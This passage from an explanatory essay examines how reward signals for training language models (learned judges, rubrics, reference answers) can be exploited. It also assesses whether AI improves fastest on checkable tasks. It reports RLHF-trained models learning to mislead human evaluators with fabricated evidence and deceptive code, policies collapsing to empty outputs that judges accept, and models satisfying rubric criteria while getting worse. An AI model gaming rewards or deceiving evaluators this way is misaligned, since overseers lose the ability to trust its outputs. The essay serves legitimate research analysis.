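| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the difference. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become careless either. After training, the reading model's made-up evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote.

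Later work casts doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut each passage to about a tenth of its usual length before giving it to the policy. The remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

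Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators have the same limitation. The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming set-up had a milder version of the issue, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

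The two studies suggest that training makes a model more accurate if the reward can detect whether its answers are right, and more persuasive if it can't. Wen and colleagues' own check supports this, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, but they are still a warning about tasks where neither the evaluators nor the reward model can check the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

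### Judges that approve almost nothing

Developers also use language models to judge whether an answer is right or wrong, and over-optimisation against these judges can be abrupt. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a policy was trained on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts about mathematics problems. In five of ten runs the policy collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and was stuck there within about 170 steps. In another experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the outputs shrank to the same short phrase.

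An empty output that the judge accepts is like the triggers that always earned a reward in the arithmetic experiments. It earns a reward on every problem, so once the policy produces only that output, training does not move it back towards solving the problems.

Li, Wu and Liu then trained the judge to reject the kinds of bad output they had found. The average number of wrongly accepted outputs fell from 655 to 42 per run, and none of the runs that had collapsed before collapsed again. A new search still found outputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so the training fixed known weaknesses better than unknown ones.

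Using several judges may help less than it seems. In a study by Kohli, a panel of nine leading models shared so many errors that it was worth only about two independent votes.

More accurate judges tend to be safer. *Checking the Checkers* describes one set of experiments in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But these accuracies were measured on fixed sets of answers, and the collapses happened on outputs that hardly anyone would think to include in a test.

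### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

A judge can also rank every answer correctly and still provide a poor training signal. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three summaries, whose true quality is 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Summary | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Judge 1 ranks all three summaries correctly, while judge 2 swaps B and C. Under the plain policy-gradient step from the earlier partial-credit example, summary A's log-odds score rises by 0.007 with judge 1 and by 0.167 with judge 2. True quality therefore rises 12.5 times as fast at first with the less accurate judge.

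Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is how much the judge's scores vary across the outputs the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

As the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousandth as large, the minimum time is ten times as long. The formula doesn't include accuracy because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them.

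The main experiment used a larger reward model to supply the "true" reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several judges. The judges' scores were first put on a common scale, so that a judge with larger raw scores had no advantage.

| Judge | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's outputs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained on an existing set of other outputs | 0.31 | 59% |
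| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward with the scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed judge made no ranking errors, but it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect judges improved the policy more than the true reward did. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.40 for accuracy. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be read as a general rule.

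Accuracy still matters in longer runs. With an imperfect judge, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, one publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

The best judge also depends on the policy. A judge may give clearly different scores to a weak model's outputs but nearly the same score to everything a strong model writes. Benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't detect this.

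The main experiment used RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, so shrinking the gaps between a group's scores by the same factor wouldn't change its updates. But the division also magnifies tiny differences that are only noise, so a judge that can barely tell the outputs apart may still give a poor training signal.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

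Many developers have responded to these problems by replacing the single overall score with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model guided by a reference answer writes a rubric for each question and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

Here is an invented rubric for the request to explain opportunity cost. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by 12.

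| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: defines it as the value of the best alternative given up | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Important: includes an example | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pitfall: avoids adding up several alternatives | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optional: is under 150 words | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.92** | **0.58** | **1.00** |

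Each decision is narrower than "how good is this answer?", and a developer can see why an answer scored well. But the rubric gives the same credit for any example, so if A has a clear example and C has a confusing one, C still gets the higher reward, even though most readers would learn more from A. Answer B never explains what the term means and still earns more than half of the reward. Giving it zero would fix that but make the reward sparser.

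Rubrics can make a judge much more accurate. When Liu and colleagues gave an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge, its agreement with the gold judge rose from 41.7 to 60.9. For a judge they had already trained, agreement rose only from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies trained on the trained judge with rubrics still ended up over-optimised, so rubrics did not make the judge safe to optimise in this experiment.

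The errors have two sources, which call for different remedies. One is the judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones. These errors weren't random. Random errors at those rates would only slow training a little, as they do when a program is the checker, but here the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% as training went on.

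The other source is the rubric. A stronger judge's errors did not grow in this way, but when other judges compared answers without a rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had apparently met the written criteria while getting worse on qualities the rubric omitted, although the judges without a rubric may have been biased. A better judge can't fix this, because it still applies the same incomplete rubric.

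Results therefore depend heavily on how the rubric is written. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, policies scored 35.9 when trained on rubrics whose writer had a reference answer, and 32.0 when the writer had none. In another study, leaving out some criteria lowered results gradually, while reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

Rubrics can also supplement a checker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one project that used a checker for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that reached the right answer, which a check of the final answer alone would have rewarded in full.

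A checklist, which is similar to a rubric, splits a request into separate requirements, such as writing three paragraphs, mentioning the deadline and staying polite. The reward depends on how many the answer meets. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. This is further evidence that benchmark accuracy doesn't fully predict how useful a judge is for training. Checklists work best when a request has clear parts. They help less with a request like "Write something that will cheer my sister up", because its only requirement is as hard to judge as the whole answer.

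### Giving the grader a reference answer

When a grader has a reference answer, it only has to check whether the model's answer means the same thing, such as whether "about one and a half metres" matches "1.5 m". It gives a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. This works for questions that have short answers but no fixed format, in subjects such as chemistry, law and economics.

The gains can be modest. TinyV, another system that *Checking the Checkers* covers, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter grader only when a rule-based checker has rejected an answer. The grader recovered some right answers that the rules had missed and added 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Each training step took about 6% longer. These gains are relative to a rule-based checker, not a single quality score.

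The grader also brings back the risk of false positives. On MATH-500, one language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Even a perfect grader of final answers would not assess the rest of the output, such as whether the explanation was sound or easy to follow.

### Using the probability of the reference answer

It is also possible to use the reference answer without any judge. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, do this with a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, but not its answer. The program then adds the reference answer $y^*$ and uses the probability that the policy gives it as the reward:

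$$R=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Suppose the policy's reasoning about the primes below 20 leaves it with a 60% chance of answering 77. An ordinary checker would give that reasoning a reward of 1 six times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives it 0.6 every time. Both rewards average 0.6, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to sample. Zhou and colleagues prove that if only one answer is correct, the two methods have the same objective, and VeriFree's updates are no noisier than the checker's.

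Training raises the probability of both the reasoning and the reference answer in proportion to the reward. If the reasoning ends with seven apples and the right answer is six, the policy gives "six" a low probability, so the reward is low and training does little to teach the policy to give the right answer after wrong reasoning. Earlier methods raised the right answer's probability by the same amount whatever the reasoning, which may be why they did worse than training with a checker.

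On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate model as the grader gave 47.0%. VeriFree therefore matched that result without the extra computation of running a grader or the risk of the policy exploiting it.

Long answers are harder for this method. If the policy gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12. A related method, RLPR, uses the average probability per token instead, which here is 0.9. *Checking the Checkers* reports how well different methods separate right answers from wrong ones on general questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RLPR scored about 0.90, a grader model 0.69 and a rule-based checker 0.61.

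Neither method gives proper credit for a right answer worded differently from the reference. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the policy reasons correctly to 1.6, the probability of "8/5" may still be close to zero. Zhou and colleagues found that one reference answer was usually enough to learn from, and that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly. That is reassuring for exam questions, where right answers differ mainly in format. But two good letters of condolence may have hardly a sentence in common, so the probability the policy assigns to one is a very poor measure of the quality of the other.

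## Does AI improve fastest where answers can be checked?

When a program can't check a model's answers, developers can still train the model with a learned judge, a rubric or a reference answer, but these rewards are usually less reliable. AI should therefore have improved most at tasks a program can check. Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy both predicted this, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to test parts of the prediction.

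### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this the "verifier's law". Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy asks how well an AI system can practise a task and names three conditions that partly overlap with Wei's. The table applies both lists to two tasks.

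| Condition | Proving a theorem in Lean | Choosing a research project |
|---|---|---|
| Wei: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once they agree on the formal statement | Experts often disagree |
| Wei: a check takes seconds | Usually | It can take years |
| Wei: many checks can run at once | Yes | Only as many as there are experts |
| Wei: the result closely follows quality | Yes | A good project can fail through bad luck |
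| Wei: scores are graded | No, a proof is either valid or not | Roughly, since experts can rank projects |
| Karpathy: resettable (a new attempt can start) | Yes | No, the time and money are gone |
| Karpathy: efficient (many attempts are possible) | Yes | No |
| Karpathy: rewardable (an automated process can score an attempt) | Yes | No |

Wei's explanation is that a model learns most when developers can make many updates and each one carries a strong signal. Wei also thinks the speed of these updates is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

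A task can meet Karpathy's conditions even if people disagree about what is good. One of his examples of a verifiable task is maximising the time people spend watching videos. A program can measure that time, so AI can become very good at increasing it, whether or not the videos are worth watching.

Karpathy compares AI today with computing in the 1980s, when the best sign that computers would take over a job was that someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. He expects AI to improve fastest at mathematics, code and puzzles, and more slowly at creative and strategic work and tasks that need context and common sense. AI can improve at these slower tasks only by imitating examples or by generalising from other training, and Karpathy suggests we can only hope for such generalisation.

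If AI improved just as quickly, for a similar effort, at tasks that no program can check, that would be evidence against both predictions. Wei also predicts, more boldly, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Open problems are a poor test of this. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. If AI stops finding smaller ones, the best known answer may already be the smallest possible. Checkable tasks that people find easy are a better test because we know they can be solved.

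Neither list includes the starting model's ability, though a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from a right-or-wrong check. Graded scores would help, but Wei accepts that most benchmarks don't have them and suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems. The average shows how often a model succeeds, but it doesn't help the model with the problems it always fails.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

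The strongest support comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Agents directed by the company's staff finished it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments.

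Both projects translated known proofs, but AI has also produced new ones. In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. AI agents produced the proof under a mathematician's guidance, and a computer checked the main theorems.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that this is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A program can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it has helped anyone understand the subject. So part of mathematics is hard to score, and AI's success at solving problems is much weaker evidence of progress in that part.

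Software shows a similar pattern. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. A rewrite is unusually easy to check because the new program should behave the same way as the old one.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

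Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their main example, they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

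Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap when testing six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour within the company. By September 2026, its agents could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. This is weaker evidence about what models can do, because a company may want people to make those decisions even if a model could make them well.

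*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that benchmarks suggest can manage eight-hour tasks would manage only tasks of about 15 minutes in internal work.

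But work inside a company differs from a benchmark in ways other than how easy it is to check. The instructions may be vague, the agent may lack background that every employee has, and some requests may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison therefore shows how much performance drops on real work, but not how much of the drop comes from the lack of a checker.

These results also show the gap at only one point in time. Showing that it is growing would require measuring both kinds of task at least twice, on comparable scales. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which would provide part of that evidence.

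### Progress on work that people judge

Some repeated measurements of open-ended work already show improvement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Over a year, the designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR's staff still considered none of the designs useful, so the bar was presumably set below usefulness. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

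It is hard to tell whether this is slower than progress in software, because a change from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" can't be expressed as a multiple, the way a doubling of a time horizon can. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that somebody paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 16 times as high. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

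This is the best evidence against a simple version of the prediction, in which AI improves quickly only where a program can check the answer. It's less of a problem for Wei's version, because tasks can have the properties Wei lists to different degrees. A freelance project comes with a description of what the client wants, and a judge can compare the result with a professional's. These projects may be more like the backflip, which people could judge easily without a formula, than like choosing a research project.

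Part of the rise could also come from models getting better at hiding their mistakes from judges. This seems unlikely to explain most of such a large change, since judges would fail an obviously incomplete project however well the agent presented it.

### Checkable tasks that models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a suitable test of Wei's bolder prediction. Its 544 questions are easy for people, so all of them are clearly solvable. The Google researchers started from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, then tested 18 models.

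On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Rare errors can add up to a drop of this size. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time.

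Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text, as you'd expect if the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason. So an easily checked answer isn't enough for reliable performance. Still, scores this high on questions chosen to be hard for models support Wei's prediction more than they contradict it.

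OpenAI's internal results show a larger exception. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Tests can show whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so these tasks should be fairly easy to verify. They may be much harder than checking a training run. Success rates depend on how difficult a task is as well as how easily the results can be checked, so a comparison that ignores difficulty can overstate the case for either side.

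### Two results from alignment research

Two results from August 2026 can be compared more closely because both come from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

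*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's margin over chance was little more than a third of people's.

Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, she reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so these results don't show that models' judgement is getting worse. They do suggest that general progress between August and November didn't make models better at this task.

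Even people agree with the labels only about three quarters of the time, so the task lacks an agreed truth, the first of Wei's properties. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

The comparison also shows that a check helps when a model is being used, not only in training. An agent working on a measurable failure can try a method, measure the result and discard the method if it doesn't work. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 20% chance of working. If it can test ten independent ideas, it has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works. If it has to choose one without testing any, and can't tell which are more likely to work, its chance is 20%. The agents in the first study could therefore have beaten experienced researchers without being better at judging which ideas were promising.

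Wei describes the same advantage in AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It works on one problem at a time and doesn't need to generalise to others, because even a single solution to an open problem can be valuable.

To separate the two effects, researchers could give models the TASTE proposals again and let them run a small experiment on each before choosing. If the models then scored as well as humans, their main problem would have been a lack of measurements. Otherwise, it would more likely have been poor judgement.

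### Measurement, money and transfer

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, and we can't conclude from AI's success on the others that it succeeded because they were easy to check. Lee (2026) says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's tasks had the same limitation, since they were well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

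*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports a search of METR's records for properties that make agents much stronger at some tasks than at others. The search gave almost no support to any hypothesis, which the author attributes mostly to the method and the data. The result may also be due to nearly all of METR's tasks being checkable, which leaves too few uncheckable tasks for comparison.

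Even on checkable tasks, measurements of progress can rest on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that early estimates depended on only 14 tasks in the most important range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours. The estimate came from a curve fitted to all the model's results, including its failure on every task that took two to four hours. With so few tasks, a company could raise its score by buying training data on similar subjects.

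Better measurements get more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For open-ended tasks, experts would also have to judge every output.

Investment is another possible cause. AI companies have worked on programming and mathematics, for which they can buy training environments and find a great deal of text. They chose these subjects partly because a program can check the answers, so checking may speed up progress partly by attracting investment. The cause matters to a developer considering a task that has received little attention. Spending more on a hard-to-check task could produce similar gains if money and data explain most of the difference, but it would achieve less if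 the quality of the reward does.

A checkable task that companies haven't trained for can help separate these explanations. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a program can score. Epoch AI suggests this is because the models had to work without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on. This fits the idea that a check helps only when developers train with it. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest acceleration reliably.

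Skills learned on checkable tasks may also transfer to other work. An agent that learns to plan, use software and correct its mistakes while programming could use the same skills on a freelance design project. If transfer is strong, AI could improve at open-ended work without anyone finding a good reward for it. Wei's claim about training could still be true, but the lag Karpathy expects would be smaller.

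The evidence for transfer is mixed. R1-Zero's rule-based training helped much less with general requests than with mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics, and one often improved on other tasks where the other got worse. Transfer may work better in today's leading models, which are much stronger. But developers also train these models with learned judges and rubrics, and they rarely publish enough detail to show which kind of training produced a gain like the one on the Remote Labor Index.
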